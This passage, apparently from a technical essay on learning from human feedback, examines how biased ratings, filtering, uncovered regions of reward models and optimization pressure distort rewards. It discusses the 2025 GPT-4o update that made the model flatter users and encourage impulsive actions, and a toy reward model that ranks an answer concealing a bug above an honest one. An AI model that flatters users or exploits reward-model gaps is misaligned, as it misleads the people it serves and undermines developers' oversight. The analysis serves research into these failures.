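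Their simulations are more useful for showing how little can be learned from the ratings alone. The researchers treated GPT-4's scores on a public dataset as the truth and simulated users who rated some replies more readily than others. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that allowed for selective response, but had only weak information about the response rates, were still off by 22 to 33 points. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points when the models were given rough prior knowledge of how often users give a thumbs-up and how much more often they give a thumbs-down.

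### Who labels and who votes

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who may be more willing to label photographs of possible violations and more likely to see a violation where others don't. In their 2026 course, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter describe crowdworkers in general as younger, more educated and poorer than the general population, and as spending more time at home and alone. A developer who sees only the finished labels can't tell how much of this difference comes from undercoverage and how much from nonresponse.

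Self-selection matters only if it changes the labels, and for some tasks it does. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite two studies in which models made different predictions depending on whose labels they were trained on, such as women's or men's. According to the 2026 course, machine learning researchers typically don't correct for this with survey weights, partly because large labeling projects collect only about three labels per item, too few for any one item's labels to represent a population.

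Self-selection is much stronger when users rate replies inside a product. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The random sample of 372 users produced about 36,000 turns in 6,300 conversations. Users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and in 2% of conversations. The sample included only people who had made more than 10 requests, so it left out anyone who tried the assistant briefly and gave up.

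Nam and colleagues also had a language model judge the sentiment of what users typed next. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. These figures don't show how often users were unhappy relative to how often they were happy, because a developer whose code still fails has to write back to get it fixed, while one whose code works can leave. Nonresponse therefore biases written reactions too, toward complaints. Written reactions may also understate the complaints of people who quit. Users with more negative sentiment in the first weeks were slightly less likely to return later, with a correlation of only 0.15.

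It's harder to say which way thumbs ratings are biased. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022), a paper on online reviews, describes people with extreme experiences, good or bad, as more likely to leave a rating than people with moderate ones. Ratings of that kind would underrepresent moderate experiences, and the average could be too high or too low. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were somewhat more likely to have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If people use a chatbot daily because they like it, their greater participation would push ratings upward, but the association was weak. Among the 78 respondents who reported giving no feedback through ChatGPT's interface, the most common reason was not knowing they could.

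Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had given feedback, so the 76% of their respondents who had used the thumbs doesn't show how often ordinary users do. The researchers say their sample represents neither ChatGPT users nor the subset who submit feedback. The 0.6% from Google's logs better indicates how rare such ratings can be, at least in a workplace tool.

Whether users report a problem through the thumbs also depends on the kind of problem. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) gave participants scenarios in which an AI feature had gone wrong. Participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant replies. For replies they considered more serious, such as potentially harmful ones, some instead looked for a reporting link or customer support, or wanted to raise the issue with the chatbot itself. A developer who trains only on thumbs could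 therefore have the fewest ratings, relative to how often the problem occurs, for the replies that worried users most. The study doesn't estimate how often this happens in real use.

Some products collect only positive signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love Reactions", a heart that users can attach to a reply. The researchers chose hearts, although they are sparse, because their meaning is clear and they correlate with longer-term satisfaction. A missing heart is much less clear, since the user might have disliked the reply, thought it was fine, or never used hearts at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about copying text, which a satisfied user may have no reason to do.

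Whether a user compares two replies at all can depend on their reaction to the first. The ChatGPT interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied let people regenerate a reply and then say whether the new one was better, worse or the same. People presumably regenerate replies mainly when the first one disappoints them. Those comparisons would then include few good first replies, and the second reply would win more often than it would on a random sample of prompts.

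### Skips, ties and disagreement

Paid annotators skip far less than users do, partly because many labeling tasks don't let them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe an experiment that offered half of the labelers a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. This is expected, since removing 3% of the answers can shift a percentage by at most 3 points. Skipped answers can still matter if they are concentrated in one part of the data. In another study they cite, labelers marked themselves uncertain more often on some genres of text, and the model trained on the data also did poorly on those genres.

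An annotator who has no preference and can't skip must still pick a response, which replaces a missing label with a possibly meaningless one. The survey literature gives more reason to worry about this than the 3% figure does. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite research in which adding a "don't know" option to opinion surveys dramatically shifted the answers. Comparing two concrete responses is often easier than giving an opinion on public policy, as they acknowledge, so labeling may fall somewhere between the two findings.

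Ties cause a different problem, because the basic Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to a tie. Suppose annotators compare brief answers with detailed ones on 100 similar prompts. They prefer the detailed answer 30 times and the brief one 10 times, and call the other 60 ties. If the developer drops the ties, detailed answers win 75% of the remaining comparisons, which implies a reward difference of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 60% and a difference of 0.41, so dropping the ties nearly triples the apparent strength of a mild preference.

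Filtering by agreement exaggerates preferences in a similar way. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently, each prefers response A with probability p, and the developer keeps the pair only if all three agree. Then

probability of keeping the pair = p³ + (1 − p)³

probability that a kept pair favors A = p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

At p = 0.7, the developer keeps 37% of such pairs, and 93% of those favor A. For any p, the filter cubes the odds, which triples the Bradley-Terry reward difference. If it triples every difference, the ranking of responses stays the same, but the policy will move as far from its reference as if the developer had cut the KL penalty τ to a third of its value.

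The filter also changes which subjects remain. It keeps 86% of the pairs on which people split 95 to 5, but only 28% of those on which they split 60 to 40. A developer might generate responses that express different values, as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment, and then lose many of the resulting comparisons because annotators with different values disagreed about them. There are good reasons to filter, since disagreement can also come from careless work or a badly written task, but a filter based only on agreement can't distinguish a careless annotator from one who holds a minority view.

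Ghafouri and colleagues describe filtering or down-weighting such items as current practice in training reward models. Published rates are much harder to find for ties and discarded pairs than for thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so it is unclear how much data well-known datasets lose this way. A developer could settle much of the question with little effort by releasing the number of pairs before and after each filter, broken down by topic.

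### Excluding inconsistent annotators

A developer can also filter out annotators instead of individual pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether annotators gave similar scores to similar material in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent, and found inconsistency in 20% of the matched cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored the chatbot's reply 10, 50 and 100. Another rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm, and rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0.

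These are measurement errors, or at least signs that the annotators had no stable judgment to measure. Excluding those annotators then creates nonresponse, because the developer loses all of their labels, including the careful ones. This does no harm if they would, on careful reflection, have judged much as the others did. Otherwise, the exclusion reduces measurement error but adds nonresponse error.

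PluriHarms had 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators lean toward permissive judgments and don't simply add noise.

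The abstract describes the 13 points as the shift that filtering causes, but the analysis reports them as the difference between the two halves. Removing a group shifts the mean by that group's share of the ratings times the difference between the remaining group's mean and the removed group's mean. If the filter removed the whole less consistent half, and both halves contributed the same number of ratings, the mean would rise by about 6.6 points.

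The pattern could also be partly a product of the scale. An annotator who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will tend to look reliable. If so, the filter would partly select for strictness. But the examples of near-opposite ratings for the same content show that some of the inconsistency is real, and few developers would want to train on those ratings. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of who was inconsistent, so the exclusion probably wouldn't remove an entire social group.

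Neither version of the data is known to be closer to what people think after reflection. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. PluriHarms contains ratings of single prompts, so the 18.6% may not apply to comparisons between responses. Still, the result shows that filtering, which many developers would regard as routine cleaning, can change the majority label on nearly one item in five.

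### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on user ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released the update over April 24 and 25. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of good judgment. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

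The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor more agreeable replies. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations contributed in some cases.

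OpenAI's checks before release did not detect the model's sycophancy. Offline tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which OpenAI judged by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the trial users had responded well.

OpenAI did not diagnose nonresponse, and its account does not include how many users rated replies or how they differed from those who didn't. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", which is a claim about what the ratings measure. A user may sincerely like a reply that turns out to be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, found about 50 instances in which users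 had adopted distorted beliefs that the AI had validated and appeared to have acted on them. Most still held those beliefs, so asking for more ratings probably would not have produced many thumbs-down.

Research on paid annotators also suggests that a reward model could learn to favor agreement even if every user rated every reply. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarize earlier work that found responses matching a user's views were more likely to win in existing human preference data. Those preferences came from comparisons that people had completed.

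Nonresponse could have made things worse only if its effect on the odds of a positive rating varied with the kind of reply, which it doesn't in the simple thumbs example. If pleased users are four times as likely to respond as displeased users, whatever the reply, those odds rise fourfold for every kind of reply. Replies that please 80% of users would show 94% positive ratings, and replies that please 60% would show 86%. The order stays the same, and a reward model that fits the log-odds would add the same constant to both scores, which has no effect on training.

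Nonresponse favors flattery only if response rates also depend on the kind of reply. Suppose flattering and candid replies each please 60% of users, and displeased users rate either kind 1% of the time. If pleased users rate flattering replies 4% of the time but candid ones only 2%, then 86% of the ratings on flattering replies will be positive, compared with 75% on candid ones. A reward model trained on these ratings would score flattery higher even though users liked both equally. Pleased users could plausibly rate flattering replies more often, since a warm reply may invite a warm reaction, but OpenAI has not published rating rates by kind of reply, which would show whether they do.

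Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Lowe understood that the update was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs. But the company had used feedback from ChatGPT before. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that users' flags on false statements, together with other labeled comparisons, were used to train the reward models that reduced GPT-4's factual errors. That feedback was narrower because a user who flags a false statement identifies a particular fault, while a user may give a thumbs-up for accuracy, warmth or agreement.

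Given the published evidence, the most likely explanation is OpenAI's, that users who rate replies tend to like agreeable ones and the update gave their ratings too much influence relative to other signals. Collecting ratings from the majority who don't rate would help if those who do are unrepresentative, but if most people enjoy being agreed with, a complete set of ratings would reward the same behavior.

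## What a reward model does where it has no comparisons

The unlearned region of a reward model consists of the responses whose relative reward the comparisons don't determine. The model's scores for these responses come from its starting weights, a penalty on large weights, or what the underlying language model learned in pretraining. These scores can be right or wrong, and they look the same as any other scores.

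### A feature that never differs

The simplest case is one that Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) analyze in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, where the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Let w be the weights, and let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is −log σ(w · d), which depends on the two responses only through d. Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss, which for feature j is

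slope = −(1 − σ(w · d)) × d_j

If feature j never differs within a pair, d_j is always zero, and so is the slope of the loss with respect to the feature's weight. The weight then keeps its initial value, however many pairs the developer collects. If training also penalizes large weights, the weight shrinks toward zero. Neither value reflects what annotators think of the feature.

Suppose a reward model scores answers with a weighted sum of two features, helpfulness and whether the answer conceals an error (1 if it does, 0 if not). In every training pair, either both answers conceal an error or neither does. Training therefore sets the weight on helpfulness to 1 but leaves the weight on concealment at its initial value of +0.3. An honest answer with helpfulness 1.0 scores 1.0. A concealing answer with helpfulness 0.9 scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the model scores it higher even though it is less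 helpful and conceals an error.

Other weights on concealment would fit the same data equally well.

| Weight on concealment | Score of honest answer | Score of concealing answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Honest |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Honest |
| +0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Concealing |

All three versions predict the same probabilities for every training pair. They also have the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, because the answers in those pairs don't differ in concealment either. A weight of zero, which looks safest, makes the model indifferent to concealment. An answer that hid a bug would then score higher than the honest one if hiding the bug made it seem slightly more helpful.

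A preference is measurable from the labels only if the compared responses differ in the feature it concerns. Even if half the pairs in this dataset consisted of two concealing answers, their labels would show only which of the two is more helpful. The annotators' dislike of concealment, however strong, therefore isn't measurable here.

Theoretical guarantees can hold even when the weight on an uncovered feature is badly wrong. Yao and colleagues judge a learned reward by how well it reproduces the true reward differences within the training pairs. By this measure, the best achievable error is proportional to the number of features, m, divided by the number of comparisons. If only k features matter, k log(m/k) replaces m, so for 4,000 features of which 40 matter, the numerator is about 184 instead of 4,000. But if no training pair differed in concealment, a learned weight of +0.3 on concealment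 would add nothing to the measured error, even if the true weight were −5. Assuming that most weights are zero would give the uncovered feature a weight of zero, which is correct if the feature doesn't matter.

Some undetermined quantities are harmless, such as the absolute level of the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this level can differ between prompts. This makes scores hard to compare across prompts but does not affect the optimal policy, which depends only on the relative scores of responses to the same prompt.

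### Features that always vary together

A feature can differ in every pair and still have an undetermined weight. Suppose the more accurate answer in each pair is also more confident by the same amount. The labels then determine only the sum of the two weights, say 1. The data fit equally well with all the weight on accuracy, all of it on confidence, or an equal split. A penalty on squared weights selects the equal split, in which a confident wrong answer and a hesitant accurate one both score 0.5. A penalty on absolute weights, the usual way to favor solutions with few features, is the same for all three.

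Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this problem in simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth. The researchers generated 52,326 comparisons using a known true reward. Nearly all the movements approached the face from the front, where getting closer to the mouth also means moving further back. The learned reward rose as the spoon moved further back, even after it passed the mouth and went behind the head. This reward ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

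A reward model can learn a misleading cue instead of the intended goal even when some training cases separate the two. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small navigation tasks with misleading cues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples fade when it stops moving. Successful runs end with the agent stopped at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but the agent can produce it by stopping anywhere. In others, the misleading cue held in only 90% of training cases. With standard methods, results varied widely across five random seeds, mainly because the reward model learned the intended goal in some runs and the misleading one in others. The 10% of exceptions contained the information needed to identify the right goal, but training did not always find it.

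### Pretraining and shortcuts

A neural reward model is built on a pretrained language model that already represents much of a text's topic, tone and style, rather than on a fixed list of features. Training on comparisons changes parameters that affect all responses, so it also changes scores in the unlearned region. How those scores change depends partly on which responses the pretrained model represents similarly.

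Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each version. For every task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks with human comparisons. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more. Even when reward models agree, they can be wrong. In one example, they all gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

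Where a reward model has no comparisons, its score may reflect a shortcut, an easily detected feature that went with approval in the training data. Length is the standard example. Suppose the training responses run from 50 to 400 words and the reward model learns to add 0.002 points per word. Length then adds at most 0.7 points within the data. If the same slope continues, a 2,000-word response scores 3.2 points above an otherwise equal 400-word one, which implies that people would prefer it 96% of the time, even though no annotator saw a response that long. Formatting can have the same effect. If bullet points went with approval in the comparisons, the reward model may also reward them in a condolence letter.

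Other shortcuts may start in pretraining. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a model's vocabulary as the whole answer to a prompt. The researchers asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored about 128,000 possible answers with each reward model based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 with each one based on Google's Gemma 2. More common English words tended to score higher in eight of ten reward models. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in five models, and in eight when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. A word's frequency has little to do with how good an answer it is, and the researchers suggest that the base models' tendency to predict common words carried over into the rewards.

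### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied this inheritance more systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They tested ten leading public reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The main test used two dictionaries compiled by psychologists, one of 263 words and one of 2,040. The smaller one distinguishes words about individual goals (agency), such as "success" and "freedom", from words about relationships (communion), such as "love" and "family".

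On prompts about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. In a separate analysis of all the tokens shared by the two vocabularies, the top ten for Gemma-based models contained an average of five communion words and no agency words. The top ten for Llama-based models contained an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so communion words were more common in both.

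Results from the larger dictionary, which covers five moral concepts, were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher both as the best thing and as the worst thing, and Gemma-based models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. These rankings could reflect a moral outlook less than a general tendency to give such words high scores.

Public reward models differ in size and training as well as in base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, and several developers trained them in different ways. The researchers therefore looked for the same difference before any reward training, and found it in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma chat models and their pretrained versions assigned to agency and communion nouns.

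They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. The formula for the optimal policy can be turned around, so that for any two models

implied reward = τ × log(probability under model 2 / probability under model 1) + constant

This is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. The raw ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would produce, so the researchers also weighted it by how likely the models were to use each token. In the weighted reward for turning a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, "Freedom" ranked first among more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models tested, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

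In a controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings, and scored the full vocabulary every 1,000 steps. On Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On subsets of a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data produced a smaller final gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 leaned toward communion more strongly than the Gemma model, and its gap with Llama persisted even at 106,000 comparisons.

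The researchers also examined Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a large gap. But that group used a method meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values. The result therefore shows that a large dataset doesn't guarantee convergence, but not that the gap would remain after ordinary training on that many comparisons.

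In the linear example, the weight on concealment would remain undetermined at any sample size. In the experiment, the gap narrowed as the dataset grew, so the comparisons must have carried some information about agency and communion, presumably because some of the compared responses differed in related ways. If a feature differs in only 1% of pairs, only those pairs affect its weight, and the starting value can persist through long training. The experiment therefore fits sparse coverage better than none at all.

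### From single words to long responses

Researchers can score every possible one-word answer, but users rarely want one, and conversational datasets presumably contain few comparisons between them. The test therefore mostly examines the reward model in its unlearned region, which makes it good for finding inherited tendencies but less useful for judging how much they affect ordinary scores. In a 300-word response, the choice between "freedom" and "love" may affect the score much less than whether the answer is correct.

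Evidence on longer answers is limited. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring and low-scoring answers by swapping tokens, using one Gemma-based reward model. Some patterns from the single-word test reappeared in answers of two or three tokens and in somewhat longer ones, but many of the high-scoring sequences were ungrammatical. They didn't formally test effects such as framing on longer answers, and they say it is unclear how their findings interact with the KL penalty when a developer trains a policy. The 2026 paper suggests, based on the highest-scoring words, that the biases will appear in such policies, but its evidence consists of reward scores and token probabilities.

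*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from full sentences. The researchers trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets from which they had removed the political content they could find. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matching topics. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. The lean was usually greater in larger models. It was strongest on labor unions and reversed on the death penalty.

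Fulay and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Differences in wording between true and false statements might explain the result on one dataset but not on the other three. Pretraining is a plausible source, since it includes a lot of political text, but the researchers didn't test this. Their results show that scores for whole sentences can differ systematically on a subject that the training pairs barely covered.

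### When the gap does no harm

The lack of comparisons in the unlearned region does not imply that scores there are usually wrong. Almost every response that a reward model scores is new to it, so a model that needed direct evidence about each one would be useless. Developers start from pretrained models so that the reward model can generalize from a limited number of comparisons.

In the concealment example, concealment had its own feature. A pretrained model might instead represent hiding a bug as similar to other kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a source. Suppose annotators often compared invented sources with real ones, and the reward model learned a weight of −0.5 on a general dishonesty feature. If the concealing answer has a value of 0.8 on that feature, it scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, below the honest answer's 1.0. The reward model then penalizes concealment even though annotators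 never compared answers that differed in it, because the answers they did compare differed in dishonesty. The concealing answer could also gain reward if the pretrained model represents a concealed bug as similar to clean, confident work, which annotators tend to like. Whether a dataset leaves a behavior undetermined therefore depends on the pretrained model's representation as well as the compared pairs.

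Reward models' partial agreement with human rankings is some evidence for benign generalization. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues compared the ten reward models with EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. The models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Their average rank correlation with people was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Ignoring ties, a reward model would order about 64% of pairs the way people did, compared with 50% by chance. The models' training data probably contained few comparisons of this kind, so much of the agreement probably came from pretraining or from what the models learned from other material.

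The reward models agreed less with people on the items that people ranked lowest, where agreement arguably matters more. The correlation was 0.08 for the 100 lowest-ranked items and 0.19 for the 100 highest. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most reward models placed it substantially higher. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The researchers suggest that this low ranking may be a side effect of harmlessness training, since terms for identity groups can appear in hateful text as well as in ordinary text. If so, the reward models learned to give low scores to hateful text about these groups and also give low scores to harmless mentions of them.

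EloEverything's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the items, so some of the disagreement may not be error. The difference between Llama- and Gemma-based models isn't clearly an error either, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer to the question. A developer who wants the reward to reflect annotators' values should still care about this difference, because the base model affects the scores and the annotators didn't choose it.

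A more direct test would be to choose a behavior with a clear right answer, such as admitting a mistake, remove every training pair whose responses differ in it, and then check how a reward model trained on the remaining pairs scores the ones that differ. Repeating the test on several base models would also show how much success depends on pretraining. The test would have to cover many behaviors, because a reward model that generalizes correctly about honesty might not do so about, say, deleting files without permission.

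### Scores and pairwise judgments

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and gives the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. They argue that a preference model, unlike a reward model, essentially doesn't depend on the distribution of responses used to train it. If that held in general, preference models would partly remedy poor coverage.

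The argument works when no set of scores can fit people's preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time, and C to A two thirds of the time. This can happen in a group even if each member has a consistent ranking. If all three pairs are equally common in the dataset, the best-fitting reward model gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, the best fit puts A about 0.69 points above B, which correctly predicts that people prefer A two thirds of the time. The reward differs only because the mix of comparisons differs. With unlimited data, a pairwise model would learn two thirds for each pair under either mix.

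Munos and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but its conditions limit its relevance to coverage. It applies only if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit people's preferences. It also compares distributions that contain the same responses in different proportions, so it covers how often the developer sampled each response, not which responses were left out. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data a preference model may still depend on the distribution, since its accuracy depends on how much data it has nearby. Their experiments compare policies on a summarization task, not reward and preference models trained on different sets of responses.

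A scalar reward can have an advantage over an unrestricted pairwise model on pairs that nobody compared. For 100 responses, the scalar reward has only 99 independent score differences to learn, while the pairwise model has 4,950 separate probabilities. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing each response with the next one in a chain is enough to determine every score difference, provided each of the 99 pairs has enough labels. Chen and colleagues use the same idea in their navigation tasks. Once people have placed a new run in a ranked list, the method infers its comparisons with all the other runs.

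That advantage depends on consistent preferences. If people in the A, B and C example compared only A with B and B with C, a reward model would predict that 80% prefer A to C, when only 33% do. An unrestricted pairwise model would have no evidence about A and C, so it would avoid this mistake but still wouldn't give the right answer. In practice, pairwise models are also neural networks, and they extrapolate. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to compare two answers. Its judgments about uncovered pairs would then come largely from its earlier training.

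A pairwise model wouldn't help with the concealment example either. It would learn from the same pairs, in which both answers conceal an error or neither does, so the labels would not determine how it compares a concealing answer with an honest one.

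## When optimization turns a gap into a large error

A gap's share of the data is a poor predictor of how much harm the gap can do, because training a policy against a reward model favors the responses with the highest scores, and those scores tend to be the least reliable.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a language model writes 10,000 candidate responses to a prompt, all of the same true quality, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The comparisons cover 9,900 of the candidates well, and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The other 100 lie in the unlearned region, where the standard deviation is 1. The largest error is typically about 0.4 among the 9,900 and about 2.5 among the 100. The top score therefore almost always belongs to an uncovered response and overstates its quality by about 2.5 points.

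Ordinary checks would barely detect the problem, because about 98% of randomly drawn test pairs would contain only covered responses, and the root-mean-square error over all 10,000 candidates is only 0.14.

If the uncovered responses are as good as the rest, picking one does no damage beyond the misleading score. If they are 1 point worse, their highest score falls to about 1.5, which still beats 0.4, so the reward model still picks one of them almost every time. A survey of average quality that left these responses out would be off by only 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 points, while picking the highest-scoring response loses a full point of quality. Even if the uncovered responses were 2 points worse, the reward model would still pick one more than half the time.

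The damage depends on how extensively the developer searches. If all candidates have the same true quality and each has a 1% chance of falling outside the preference data's coverage, the chance that the highest-scoring candidate falls outside it rises quickly with the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Chance that the top score is uncovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 7% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 98% |
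| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

Shrinking the gap helps much less than reducing the errors inside it. Even if only one of the 10,000 candidates were uncovered, it would still win about 35% of the time. But if the pretrained model generalizes so well that uncovered scores are as accurate as covered ones, an uncovered response wins no more often than its share of the candidates.

### Coverage coefficients

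A coverage coefficient expresses how much more often a policy produces some response than the dataset does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it for a policy π as an average over the policy's own responses:

C(π) = average under π of π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here μ(y | x) is the probability of response y under the process that generated the dataset, which they take to be the reference model. A policy that matches μ has a coefficient of 1. If a policy produces only responses from a part that makes up 1% of the data, the coefficient is at least 100. If a policy produces a response that could never have entered the dataset, the coefficient is infinite.

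The coefficient turns the reward model's error on the dataset into a limit on its error for the policy:

|average error under π| ≤ √(C(π) × mean squared error under μ)

In the example, the mean squared error over all candidates is about 0.02. For a policy that draws evenly from the 100 uncovered responses, C is 100 and the limit is 1.4. For a policy that always gives the top-scoring response, C is 10,000 and the limit is 14, although the actual error is about 2.5. The inequality describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict the actual error.

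*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) proves a sharper version for robots that plan by scoring many candidate actions. The difference between the apparent and the true gain from selection is at most the spread of the errors across the candidates times √(C − 1), with C measured relative to the candidates. Picking the best of 256 plans gives a factor of about 16, and no smaller factor is safe in general, because the error could fall mostly on the winning plan. With normally distributed scores, the best of 256 is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above average and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The worst-case factor rises from 16 to 100, so widening the search can weaken the guarantee on the true gain. In the paper's experiments, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, even though accuracy on held-out labels stayed between 0.75 and 0.97.

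The all-policy coefficient is the largest value of C(π) among the policies that training could select. For language models it can be very large. If there are 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, at least one has a probability of 10^−470 or less, and a policy that always gave that response would have a coefficient of at least 10^470.

A guarantee based on all-policy coverage requires data on every response that a mistaken reward model might rank first. With that coverage and enough comparisons, the developer can get close to the best policy simply by maximizing the learned reward. A guarantee based on single-policy coverage requires data only on the responses of one good policy, and the result is about as good as that policy, whatever else the dataset leaves out. Methods that treat every learned score as accurate typically don't have this second guarantee. *Offline Reinforcement Learning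 in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a method with the guarantee can do about as well as any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee doesn't extend to better policies that the data don't cover.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, coverage can be measured in features instead of whole responses. With d again standing for the difference in features within a pair, let Σ be the average of d dᵀ over the dataset, a matrix that records how much the compared responses differ in each direction. The linear form is then

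coverage of π = ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) × (average features under π − v)‖

where v is the feature vector of some baseline response and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse defined. Unlike C(π), this quantity multiplies the error directly, without a square root. With a single feature and λ near zero, it is the policy's shift away from the baseline divided by the typical difference within pairs. Suppose the policy shifts a feature by 1. If the feature also differs by 1 in every pair, the coefficient is 1. If it differs in only 1% of pairs, the typical (root-mean-square) difference is 0.1 and the coefficient is 10, so the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same precision. If it never differs, the coefficient grows without limit as λ shrinks.

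### Trusting the estimate or discounting it

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the linear form to compare two ways of learning from the same comparisons. Maximum likelihood is the statistical name for the usual way of training a reward model, after which the developer picks the responses with the highest scores. Pessimism scores a response, or a whole policy, by a cautious lower estimate of its reward. In their version, the developer collects all the weights that remain statistically plausible given the data, values each policy by the least favorable of them, and picks the policy whose value is then highest. This amounts to

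cautious value = estimated value − uncertainty about the weights × coverage of the policy

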